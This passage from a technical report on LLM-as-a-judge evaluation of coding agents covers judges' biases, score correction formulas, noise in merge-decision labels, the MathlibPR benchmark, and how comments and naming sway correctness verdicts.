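| Completing code | 61% | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| Chatting about code | 58% | 67% | 70% |

A judge is consistent on a pair if it picks the same option after the two swap places. The main result, that the best judges score 12 to 23 points below people, counts every inconsistent answer as wrong. On consistent pairs alone, the gap is about 3 to 15 points, although dropping the others probably removes some of the hardest cases. The human baseline of 70% comes from only 30 pairs, so its 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. The study therefore does not establish a gap in the chat setting once inconsistent answers are excluded.

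The more useful part of the study examines why judges and developers choose differently. Models and engineers described how the two options in a pair tended to differ, and a model merged these descriptions into a list of qualities. GPT-5.1 then marked which option in each pair had more of each quality. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, giving each quality a weight. They counted a mismatch when the 95% interval around a judge's weight excluded the developers' weight.

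This produced 35 mismatches. In chat, judges favoured replies with more explanation of the code, while developers preferred less. In code completion, several judges gave too little weight to explicit, clear code. For example, two completions calculated, for each day, how long it had been since a share price was higher. One handled every day in a single loop. The other set the first day's value on a separate line and started the loop on day two. The developer chose the version with the separate line, but of the eight judges that gave consistent answers, five preferred the single loop.

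Each of the 35 mismatches is between one judge and the developers on one quality, so five judges that undervalue clarity in completions account for five of them. The 16 mismatches for code completion involve only seven qualities. Some of the 35 are probably due to chance, because 13 judges and at least ten qualities in each setting require several hundred comparisons, and the method treats the developers' weights as exact although they are also estimates. The judges' biases also differ. In the editing task, DeepSeek-R1 gave clarity less weight than developers did, while Skywork Critic gave it more.

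The preference for explanation concerns the prose around the code. A judge that sees only a diff has no such prose to reward except code comments, but one that also reads the agent's pull request description may be affected. Telling the judge about the mismatched qualities does not reliably correct its judgments. When the researchers added the full list to the prompt, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on edits went from 53.8% to 54.4%, and one other model's accuracy on completions fell from 56.2% to 46.6%.

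These choices also differ from merge decisions. A developer accepting a completion wants something useful now and can fix it a moment later, whereas a maintainer is deciding what code the project's developers will have to work with long term.

### Results on summaries and commit messages

Studies of judges in software engineering often include text about code, and those results can differ sharply from results on code itself. The third task in the study by Wang and colleagues was to summarise code. The two people's scores correlated at 0.74 with each other. No prompted judge's scores correlated above 0.26 with the average of the two people's scores, while a simple measure of text overlap reached 0.47. GPT-4o once gave 5 out of 5 to a summary that recited every step of the code, and the people gave it 2.75. An average over all three tasks would have misrepresented the results on each of them.

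Judges can appear to do best on the items that people dispute. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* splits items by how closely the human raters agreed. For 400 commit messages written by developers, the contested group contains those on which the six raters' scores differed by two points or more. Half of the messages were contested on how well they explained the reason for a change:

| Agreement on the reason for a change (alpha) | All messages | Contested messages |
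|---|---|---|
| Human raters with one another | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the pooled label | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Held-out human with the pooled label of the others | 0.78 | 0.57 |

On contested messages, GPT-4 does much better than the human baseline in the first row, but its lead over the held-out human is small enough to be chance. Over all messages, it does slightly worse than the held-out human. It is clearly worse at judging how well a message describes the change itself, at 0.41 against 0.65 for a held-out human.

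Even with a held-out human, the comparison on contested items is not completely fair. The researchers label an item contested because particular people disagreed about it, so those people are bound to look unreliable on it, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. To measure this effect, the researchers took 1,163 code summaries with three human scores each, used two of the scores to decide which summaries were contested, and treated the third as the judge's. On how well the summary covered the code, this human "judge" led the other two raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so a lead of this kind is not evidence of superior judgement.

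On items where all three people gave the same score, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, and no selection effect can inflate these figures. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for clear and contested items, publishing every rater's scores, and keeping people in charge of the contested items. The same split would be useful for patches, because disagreement among developers cannot explain a judge's failures on the clear cases.

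### Correcting a score for known errors

Once an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can correct its scores. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, provides suitable numbers. A merge conflict arises when two people change the same lines in separate copies of a project, and somebody has to decide what the combined code should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether a proposed resolution was an acceptable match in meaning for the one the developers chose. Shen first tested it on 292 resolutions by older merging programs, for which human labels already existed:

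| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People found it acceptable | 117 | 64 |
| People found it unacceptable | 0 | 111 |

The judge accepted only 117 of the 181 acceptable resolutions but no unacceptable ones, so its recall was 64.6% and its precision was 100%. These counts give a kappa of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for the Google judge of bug fixes, which instead accepted many invalid patches. Correcting for a judge's errors requires knowing their direction, which kappa does not show.

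Let θ be the true share of acceptable items, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The share p that the judge accepts consists of the good items it recognises and the bad ones it lets through:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. If Shen's judge accepts 40 of 100 new resolutions, p is 0.40, q₀ is 1 and q₁ is 0.646. The formula gives 0.40 / 0.646 ≈ 0.62, so about 62 of the 100 are probably acceptable. With the Google judge, which accepted 93% of valid patches and 31% of invalid ones, 40 acceptances would imply only about 14 valid patches.

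The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. For 40 acceptances in 100, a rough 95% interval for the acceptance rate is 30% to 50%. After correction, and allowing for error in the measured recall, the interval around 62% is about 46% to 78%. For this reason, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) pairs the formula with a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of error.

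*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the correction unstable because the denominator becomes small. If a judge accepts 60% of good patches and 50% of bad ones, the denominator is the difference, 0.1, and a two-point change in the judge's acceptance rate moves the corrected score by 20 points. The formula also fails when a judge that looks for faults reports none, since zero divided by any recall is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that only independent human checks can then put a limit on the true fault rate. The same paper warns against mixing units, which for a coding score means that error rates for single criteria cannot correct a count of whole patches.

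The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on new material. This is doubtful in Shen's study, which measured those rates on the output of older merging programs and then used the judge to grade language models. On conflicts where the two changes were truly incompatible, the judge accepted 55% of GPT-5.4's resolutions and 62% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Dividing by 0.646 would raise these figures to about 85% and 96%. An acceptance rate above 64.6% would be corrected to more than 100%, an impossible score that would indicate either sampling error or a change in the judge's error rates.

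Shen presents the raw rates as lower bounds instead of applying the correction, because the judge never accepted a bad resolution in the trial. But five of the language models' 132 resolutions failed an automatic structural check (three were not valid Java and two declared something twice), and the judge accepted four of those five. Unless broken code counts as acceptable, the judge wrongly accepted some of the new resolutions, so the lower bounds are slightly too high. These errors are understandable because the judge's task was to compare meanings, and running the structural check first would prevent them.

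A safer approach is to have developers label some of the new agent's own patches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++ that starts from these labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = (share the developers accept in the sample) + λ × (share the judge accepts overall − share it accepts in the sample)

The multiplier λ controls how much weight the judge's verdicts get, and the method sets it to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose developers accept 60% of a random sample of 50 patches, while the judge accepts 42% of that sample and 40% of the agent's other 450 patches. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 60 + (40 − 42), or 58%. The judge's severity cancels out because it lowers both the 40% and the 42%. The method needs new human labels for every agent. An evaluator could reuse Shen's error rates without new labels if they were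 known to carry over.

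## Checking the judge against real merge decisions

Open-source projects already produce human labels, because every closed pull request ends in a decision to merge it or not. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 patches, while AIDev, a public dataset, held 7,685,281 pull requests by coding agents by the end of March 2026 (Hua, 2026, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). Real merge decisions also have consequences, because maintainers have to live with the bad code they merge, whereas METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions.

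An evaluator could take closed pull requests, hide the outcomes, have the judge grade each patch, and count how often its grades match the projects' decisions. This test is fair only if "merged" means the code was acceptable and "closed without merging" means it was not, and both assumptions fail often enough to affect the results.

### What a rejection means

Peralta and colleagues started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). They removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed, then read a sample of 717 by hand, 353 rejected and 364 merged. Two annotators classified each one. The rejections fell into three groups of similar size:

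- 35.7% were clear agent failures, where tests or other checks failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work.
- 31.2% had to do with workflow. The pull request was a duplicate, for example, or another change had overtaken it, or nobody had worked on it for a long time.
- 33.1% showed no reason, often because somebody closed the pull request without a comment.

Some of the unexplained rejections were probably due to bad code. Depending on how many, agent failures account for between 36% and 69% of rejections. The "agent failure" category also doesn't match mergeability exactly, because it mainly covers code that doesn't work. In a smaller sample of 30 unmerged pull requests, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) attributes ten to disagreements about design and only two to incorrect code or failing checks. A mergeability judge should catch many of those design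 problems.

Rejections unrelated to the code limit a judge's measured performance. Suppose a perfect judge ranks every good patch above every bad one, and every merged patch is good. If the workflow rejections are as good as the merged patches and all other rejections are bad, the judge's AUROC is 0.688 × 1 + 0.312 × 0.5, or about 0.84. If the unexplained rejections are also good, it falls to about 0.68. An evaluator who measured 0.68 could not tell whether the judge's errors or the labels caused the low score.

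### What a merge means

A merged patch sometimes reflects a reviewer's help as well as the agent's work. Reviewers were visibly involved in 15.4% of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read. In 7.7%, the agent revised its code after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before merging. Reviewers commonly dealt with missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks, or the project's conventions. A judge ought to penalise an agent for leaving these things undone, but when the merge label is used, the agent gets credit for the finished version.

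The opposite problem, where nobody except the author examined the code, is much more common. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests developers made with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Authors did 95% of the merging themselves, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. Such a merge shows that the developer considered the work finished, but not what anyone else thought of the code.

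The speed of merging supports the same conclusion. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev's selection of popular projects were merged within six minutes of creation. Merged pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

Review may be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the rate at which projects merged agent pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of about 14%. The 90% in Hua's later data is much higher, but the two studies count differently. *3100 Opinions* averages over projects, so a project with thousands of unreviewed merges has no more influence than a small one. It also identifies agents by their accounts, whereas Hua studied people who used Claude Code under their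 own names, mostly in their own repositories. An evaluator can't assume either figure and has to check each pull request's review record.

Hua also tested whether a better model changes merge rates. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Across five other model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

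Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. Developers who upgraded were also already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. A label that is positive for nearly every patch can't show whether a judge distinguishes good code from bad.

Facts other than the code can also predict merging very well. Yoshioka and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 64 features of each pull request, such as its size, description, discussion and the submitter's history. For agent pull requests, the model's AUROC was 0.960, and the submitter's attributes accounted for about three-quarters of its explanatory power. The model could not be used as a true forecast because one of its strongest features, whether the submitter also merged the pull request, is known only afterwards. But the result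 shows that a judge could agree with the merge record by picking up clues about the submitter.

Even before coding agents, who wrote a pull request affected whether it was merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's history with the project and ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

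Reverts, in which a project later undoes a merged change, are of limited use as an alternative label to the merge decision, partly because they are rare. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a rate of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Reverts are also ambiguous, because a project may remove sound code during a redesign, and Nachuma and Zibran declined to use them as a main outcome for that reason. A revert is a good reason to read a pull request's history, but it doesn't prove that the maintainer should have refused the original patch.

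### Merge rates do not rank the agents

If merge decisions measured code quality well, different studies should put the agents in roughly the same order. They don't. The table compares three studies that all draw on AIDev:

| Agent | Popular projects | Projects with 500+ stars, bot-only reviews removed | Python projects, raw | Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
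| Claude Code | – | 61.0% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | – | 71.4% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The first column is from Nachuma and Zibran (February 2026), and the second is calculated from Peralta and colleagues' counts. The last two are from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026), a study of 9,428 agent pull requests. Copilot ranks below Devin in the first column and above it in all the others. Claude Code ranks behind Codex and Cursor in the second column but first in the last column.

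The difference arises partly because Nachuma and Zibran divide by all pull requests, including those still open, while the other columns include only closed ones. Copilot had an unusually large share of open pull requests.

Projects also differ in how readily they merge changes, and one that merges nearly everything raises the merge rate of whichever agent its developers use. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried to remove this effect with a statistical model that gives each repository its own baseline. With this adjustment, Codex's merge rate fell from 90.0% to 73.5%, while Claude Code's rose from 75.8% to 84.3% and ranked first. The difference between those two agents was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between Cursor and Copilot.

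The adjustment does not account for task difficulty. In Kiln, one of the projects in the study, a narrow change by Codex to the test configuration was merged within about a day. A later Codex pull request stayed open for about five weeks until the developer, who had needed to fix a lot of the user interface, closed it unfinished. Both were in the same repository, so its baseline can't explain the difference.

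The adjustment also doesn't account for work that never becomes a pull request. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that Copilot opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it an issue, whereas developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. Developers who run an agent directly can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Agents also differ in how much help they get from reviewers. Reviewers gave feedback that led to revisions, or added commits, in 59% of the merged Copilot pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, but in under 1% of those by Codex.

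These differences can create a gap in merge rates between two models even when the agent software is the same. When Hua pooled a week of pull requests, those naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those naming the stronger Fable 5. Within the same developer and repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was not significant. An evaluator who checks a judge by comparing its ranking of agents with their merge rates would face all these problems.

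### MathlibPR

The most direct test of judges against merge decisions comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check, and Mathlib is its shared library, with over 1.9 million lines. If a contribution to Mathlib builds, its proofs are valid, but reviewers still have to decide whether it is readable, general enough, in the right file and not a duplicate of existing material. About 300 pull requests are waiting for review at any time, so a reliable judge would be valuable.

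*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) contains 15,895 snapshots, each showing a pull request at one point in its history. All of them build, so a judge cannot succeed by spotting broken code. Of these, 11,409 are labeled merge-ready because they are the versions that Mathlib accepted. The other 4,486 are 3,687 early versions that changed before acceptance and 799 snapshots from pull requests that Mathlib never merged.

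The judge receives one of three levels of context. The first includes the diff, the changed files, parts of the files they import, and summaries of Mathlib's rules on naming, style and documentation. The second adds reports from automatic checks, and the third adds the title and description. The judge grades eight qualities, gives a score for merge-readiness, and answers "merge-ready", "not merge-ready" or "uncertain".

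Four open models judged the full set. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each judged 500 merge-ready snapshots and 500 others at every level. The agents could also search a copy of the repository, but not its history or the internet, where they might have found the outcome. With the most context, the results were:

| Judge | Merge-ready snapshots recognised | Others recognised | Balanced accuracy | Uncertain | Invalid |
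|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 17.3% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 21.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 48.7% | 3.0% |

The table leaves out two models specialised in proving theorems, which failed to produce a usable review in over 85% of cases.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, so accepting everything would give 50%. Codex did little better, scoring 52%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 54% based on 500 snapshots of each kind. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) warns about F1, a common combination of precision and recall, which can hide this failure. About 77% of the resolved pull requests in Nachuma and Zibran's data merged, so a judge that accepted every one would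 have an F1 of about 0.87.

### Uncertain and invalid answers

Xie and colleagues count "uncertain" verdicts as errors, along with invalid answers, which are late or do not follow the required format. This is reasonable for a tool that has to answer every time, but it mixes poor judgement with poor formatting. A judge can therefore score well below 50% without being worse than a coin toss at telling good snapshots from bad.

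Claude Code is the clearest case. The published percentages imply that it gave a definite verdict on 215 of the merge-ready snapshots and was correct on about 190 of them, or 88%. It gave a definite verdict on 174 of the snapshots that were not merge-ready and was correct on about 60, or 34%. Its balanced accuracy on definite verdicts is therefore about 61%, compared with 54% for Codex. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the snapshots Claude Code answered may have been easier, but the gap between 52% and 25% in the table mostly reflects missing answers.

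AUROC, which also leaves out invalid answers, was 0.66 for Claude Code, 0.61 for Codex, 0.52 for DeepSeek and 0.48 for Qwen. The scores from Claude Code and Codex therefore distinguished slightly between ready and unready snapshots. A stricter pass mark would have caught more of the unready ones but also rejected more of the ready ones. If the scores for the two groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, balanced accuracy at an AUROC of 0.61 could be at most about 58%.

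More context did not help the agents. Codex's AUROC fell from 0.63 with the least context to 0.61 with the most, and Claude Code's fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Both agents could search the repository at every context level, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repository access.

The settings may have held both agents back. Codex ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", which turns off the extended thinking that tends to help with hard judgements. Claude Code had five minutes per snapshot and timed out on about 36% of its attempts at the third level. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and newer models with more time to think may do considerably better.

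### Why "later revised" is a noisy label

Early versions of pull requests that Mathlib eventually accepted make up 82% of the snapshots labelled not merge-ready. The label means that the code changed afterwards, but not necessarily that a reviewer objected to it. A contributor may have renamed a lemma, added an optional improvement, or updated the code because another part of Mathlib had changed. Some of these early versions would have been acceptable as they were.

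Xie and colleagues audited 30 of the pull requests that never merged. They found a documented technical concern in 20, and in 15 of those the concern applied to the snapshot and was supported by the material the judge received. They did not audit the early versions in the same way. If half of the negative snapshots had a visible fault, a perfect judge would reject only that half and have a balanced accuracy of 75%. Codex rejected only 12% of the negative snapshots, so label noise of that size would explain only part of its failure.

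Removing the 799 snapshots from never-merged pull requests changed AUROC and balanced accuracy by no more than about one percentage point for every judge, so abandoned pull requests do not explain the results. However, the remaining data still include early versions of pull requests that were later merged, and these have the least certain labels. Xie and colleagues also have no human baseline. Mathlib reviewers given the same files and no discussion might also fail to recognise many of the early versions.

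Comparing two versions of one pull request keeps the author, topic and project the same. For the 3,687 pull requests with both an early and an accepted version, Xie and colleagues checked whether the accepted version got the higher score, counting a tie as half right. With the most context, DeepSeek's accuracy was 51.1% and Qwen's was 49.1%. The coding agents judged too few complete pairs for a useful comparison.

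With the least context, DeepSeek preferred the accepted version only 38.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the benchmark takes the accepted diff from Mathlib's main branch and the early diff from the contributor's branch, so the two may differ in form as well as in quality. The check reports can also differ in form, because where the original report for an accepted snapshot was missing, the researchers generated a new one with a header that identifies it as newly generated. The judges' poor results suggest that they didn't use this clue, but a judge trained on the data could learn to.

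A judge can also reach a correct rejection for the wrong reason. Xie and colleagues compared the explanations for 12 correct rejections with the human reviewers' comments. Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two of its three cases and part of it in the third, and Claude Code identified part of it in all three. The six explanations from DeepSeek and the theorem prover Goedel were either unrelated to the reviewers' concerns or unsupported by them.

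### A later study with trained predictors

A later study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary GitHub projects as well as Mathlib, but it measures how much of people's preferences a written rubric can capture. Merge decisions are among its 42 prediction tasks. For each task, the team trained three predictors on past decisions. The first uses only the results of programs, such as whether tests pass. The second adds a model's answers to rubric criteria. The third is a language model trained on the text itself together with those results and answers.

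A predictor's signal is the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 0.5. If the third predictor reaches 0.80 and the second reaches 0.74, the rubric and programs capture 0.24 / 0.30, or 80%, of the signal. The remaining 20% is called the articulability gap. Across the software tasks, which also include votes on programming questions, the gap ranged from 8% to 28%.

This result is more encouraging for rubrics than MathlibPR's, but the two are compatible. Spangher and colleagues trained their predictors on thousands of past decisions, so they could learn which criteria mattered to the projects. The judges in MathlibPR received only written guidance. Also, a small gap shows only that the rubric predicts merging nearly as well as the trained text model, and both could still predict it poorly.

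Three rubric criteria best predicted whether a change was merged. The first two are whether the description submitted with the code explains what changed and why, and whether it is well structured and links to the relevant issues. The third is whether the change has a single purpose and is easy to review. Careful contributors may write both good descriptions and good code, but a judge could match many merge decisions by grading only the description. An evaluator should therefore also run the judge without the description and check how often it still agrees with the merge decisions.

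### A protocol for using merge decisions

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by choosing the pull requests carefully and controlling what the judge sees:

1. **Restrict the sample to reviewed pull requests.** Somebody other than the author should have reviewed the code and made the decision. Reviews by bots don't count, since many of those are language models too. This removes most of the data in some places: in Hua's sample, only about one pull request in ten had another account's approval. It also changes the mix of tasks. Among projects that merge without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* puts the unreviewed share at 69% for agents' test changes and 25% for their bug fixes, so the results should be reported by type of task.

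2. **Read the reasons.** Two people should sort the rejections into faults in the code or design, workflow reasons, and unexplained cases. Only the first group should count as unacceptable patches. At the rate that Peralta and colleagues found, an evaluator would have to read about 280 rejections to find 100 clear agent failures, though design objections would add some more. If a reviewer added commits before a merge, the evaluator should give the judge the agent's last version and label it according to what the reviewer had to fix.

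3. **Compare versions of the same pull request.** The best pairs consist of a version that a reviewer objected to and a later version that resolved the objection. The evaluator should leave out revisions that only bring the branch up to date, and should prepare both diffs in the same way. The judge grades each version separately, and the result is the share of pairs in which the later one scores higher. It is also worth checking whether the judge changed its answer on the criterion that the reviewer raised. Such pairs are scarce, since only 7.7% of the merges that Peralta and colleagues read involved feedback followed by the agent's own revisions.

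4. **Hide the outcome.** The judge should see the repository as it was before the decision, without later history, review comments, approvals or internet access. Titles need care as well. Bors, the software that merges changes into Mathlib, adds "Merged by Bors" to the title of an accepted pull request, so the evaluator has to restore the original title. GitHub also lists these pull requests as closed and not merged, so a script that relies on GitHub's merge date would label accepted work as rejected.

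5. **Use decisions made after the judge's training data ends.** Accepted code becomes part of a public repository, and a model trained on that repository may recognise it. If the training data ends in March, the test should use pull requests opened and decided from April onwards. A newer judge needs a newer sample, and comparing two judges fairly requires decisions that postdate both.

The evaluator should then report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with uncertain and invalid answers listed separately. The evaluator should also compare the judge with a simple predictor that uses only the author's history, the project and the size of the change. If the judge does no better than that predictor, its agreement with maintainers is not evidence that it can assess the code.

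## Keeping correctness apart from appearance

A mergeability score depends on whether a patch works and whether it is well written, and a judge can let one affect its grade for the other. It may accept tidy, well-commented code that doesn't work, or reject working code because it looks odd. A judge that knows the test results may also grade a patch's names and structure higher if it passed and lower if it failed. Researchers have measured the effect of appearance on correctness grades several times, but the reverse effect, though plausible, is much less studied.

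### Correctness verdicts against test results

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the same eight models. The judges received each function's description and code, and the researchers compared their verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the working Java functions but also 50% of the broken ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the working functions and 35% of the broken ones. Its agreement with the tests, measured by kappa, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

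A manual review of the mistakes suggests that appearance was only part of the problem. When judges rejected working code, they most often described faults that were not there (33% of cases) or misread a statement (19%). Less often, they judged something other than correctness, such as efficiency.

The researchers then took 332 working functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had accepted, and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a planted bug. The other behaved exactly like the original but looked slightly different, with a change such as a "while" loop in place of a "for" loop, a variable renamed "var", or an extra line that did nothing. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5 rejected about half.

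These reversals may overstate the effect of the rewrites. The experiment did not include a control in which the judge saw the unchanged function again, and since every function began with an acceptance, random variation could only produce rejections. A judge that accepted each working function with 80% probability, regardless of its appearance, would also seem to reverse itself 20% of the time. Most of the rewrites were about as tidy as the original, so the result is better evidence of unstable verdicts than of a preference for tidy code.

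### Comments, names and unused functions

A larger experiment applied the same changes to working and broken code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. They removed all comments and then made one cosmetic change at a time. The table shows the percentage of Python solutions that two of their six judges accepted as correct:

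| Change to the code | GPT-4o, working | GPT-4o, broken | Gemini 2.0 Flash, working | Gemini 2.0 Flash, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 79.7 | 36.5 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 88.1 | 48.2 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 81.3 | 39.8 |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 76.0 | 32.2 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 68.8 | 23.5 |
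| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 84.3 | 48.2 |
| One unused function added | 77.7 | 32.8 | 81.6 | 43.2 |

Most of these changes made the judge more lenient or stricter towards all code, without much affecting its ability to tell working code from broken. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two acceptance rates stays between 43 and 51 points in every row. Such a shift can distort comparisons between agents, because they comment their code differently. If half of an agent's solutions worked, adding "correct code" to all of them would raise the share that GPT-4o accepts from about 61% to 71%.

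Some changes that made code less tidy also made the judges more likely to accept it. Random names make code harder for people to read, yet they raised acceptance, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash longer names raised it more. Adding eight unused functions, which a maintainer would want removed, raised Gemini's acceptance of broken code from 36.5% to about 53%.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on working code and from 8.4 to 4.1 on broken code. But the judge's overall accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from about 72% to 67%.

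### Results from newer models

The developers of all these judges have since released newer models, which make far fewer mistakes on short functions. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six models available in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. Some of the rejected programs had real faults, and Farrag puts the false rejection rate at 3.7% after correcting the labels.

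The contrast with GPT-4-turbo's 50% and 35% is partly due to the kind of bugs tested. Most of Farrag's buggy programs had planted bugs, and GPT-4-turbo also caught about nine in ten of the planted bugs that Crupi and colleagues showed it. The mistakes models make in their own code are apparently harder to spot.

The wording of the prompt still affects the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that older judges rejected more correct code when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any fault. One risk they list is that a model may judge code by stylistic "best practices" that the requirement never mentions. Farrag repeated the experiment and found a smaller effect, with false rejections rising from 10.6% to 16.0% on the uncorrected labels.

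Farrag did not repeat the cosmetic changes, so the low error rates do not show how a reassuring comment affects the newest judges. The nearest evidence is from *CodeJudgeBench*, which reports that variable names and misleading comments affected all 26 judges it tested, including reasoning models. Its best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is no longer current either. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect on the judge they use.

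### A two-by-two test

Both errors can be measured with four versions of one patch: correct and tidy, correct and untidy, broken and tidy, broken and untidy. For the kernS bug, the evaluator could start with the project's own fix. The untidy version uses single-letter names and pastes in a helper's code instead of calling it. The evaluator then plants the same small bug in both versions and runs the tests to confirm that two of the four pass and two fail. The judge grades each patch separately for correctness and for tidiness, from 0 to 10. With invented scores:

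| Patch | Correctness grade | Tidiness grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, tidy | 9 | 8 |
| Correct, untidy | 7 | 4 |
| Broken, tidy | 5 | 6 |
| Broken, untidy | 2 | 3 |

The effect of tidiness on the correctness grade is the average difference between the tidy and untidy versions:

[(9 − 7) + (5 − 2)] / 2 = 2.5

The effect of correctness on the tidiness grade is the average difference between the correct and broken versions:

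[(8 − 6) + (4 − 3)] / 2 = 1.5

Both should be close to zero. In this example, correctness moves the correctness grade by [(9 − 5) + (7 − 2)] / 2 = 4.5 points, so tidiness has more than half as much influence on that grade as correctness does.

One set of four patches proves little, so the evaluator should average the effects over many tasks. If an effect has a standard deviation of 2 points across tasks, averaging over 50 tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 points. Random variation inflates a count of reversals but not this average, because it raises the average as often as it lowers it.

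The table from Moon and colleagues covers half of this test by showing how appearance affects verdicts on correctness. Renaming the variables raised Gemini's acceptance rate by 4.6 points for working code and 11.7 for broken code, an average of about 8. Misleading comments lowered it, so an evaluator should report each kind of untidiness separately. Averaging them together could give a figure near zero even when both strongly affect the judge.

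*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful source of edits. It introduces AxiomBench, a benchmark built with 45 rules for altering programs, sorted by the kind of damage they cause. Some rules harm only readability or design, for example by adding unexplained numbers or deeper nesting, while others break the program, such as by making a loop stop one step early. Models apply the rules, and tests confirm the result.

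The planted bug should not make the code look worse, because then the judge would have good reason to lower the tidiness grade. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" is suitable, but deleting a block of input checks may not be. Planted bugs also tend to be easy to find, so the set should include real patches by agents that failed tests, each with a tidied copy that still fails the same tests.

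### Running the tests first

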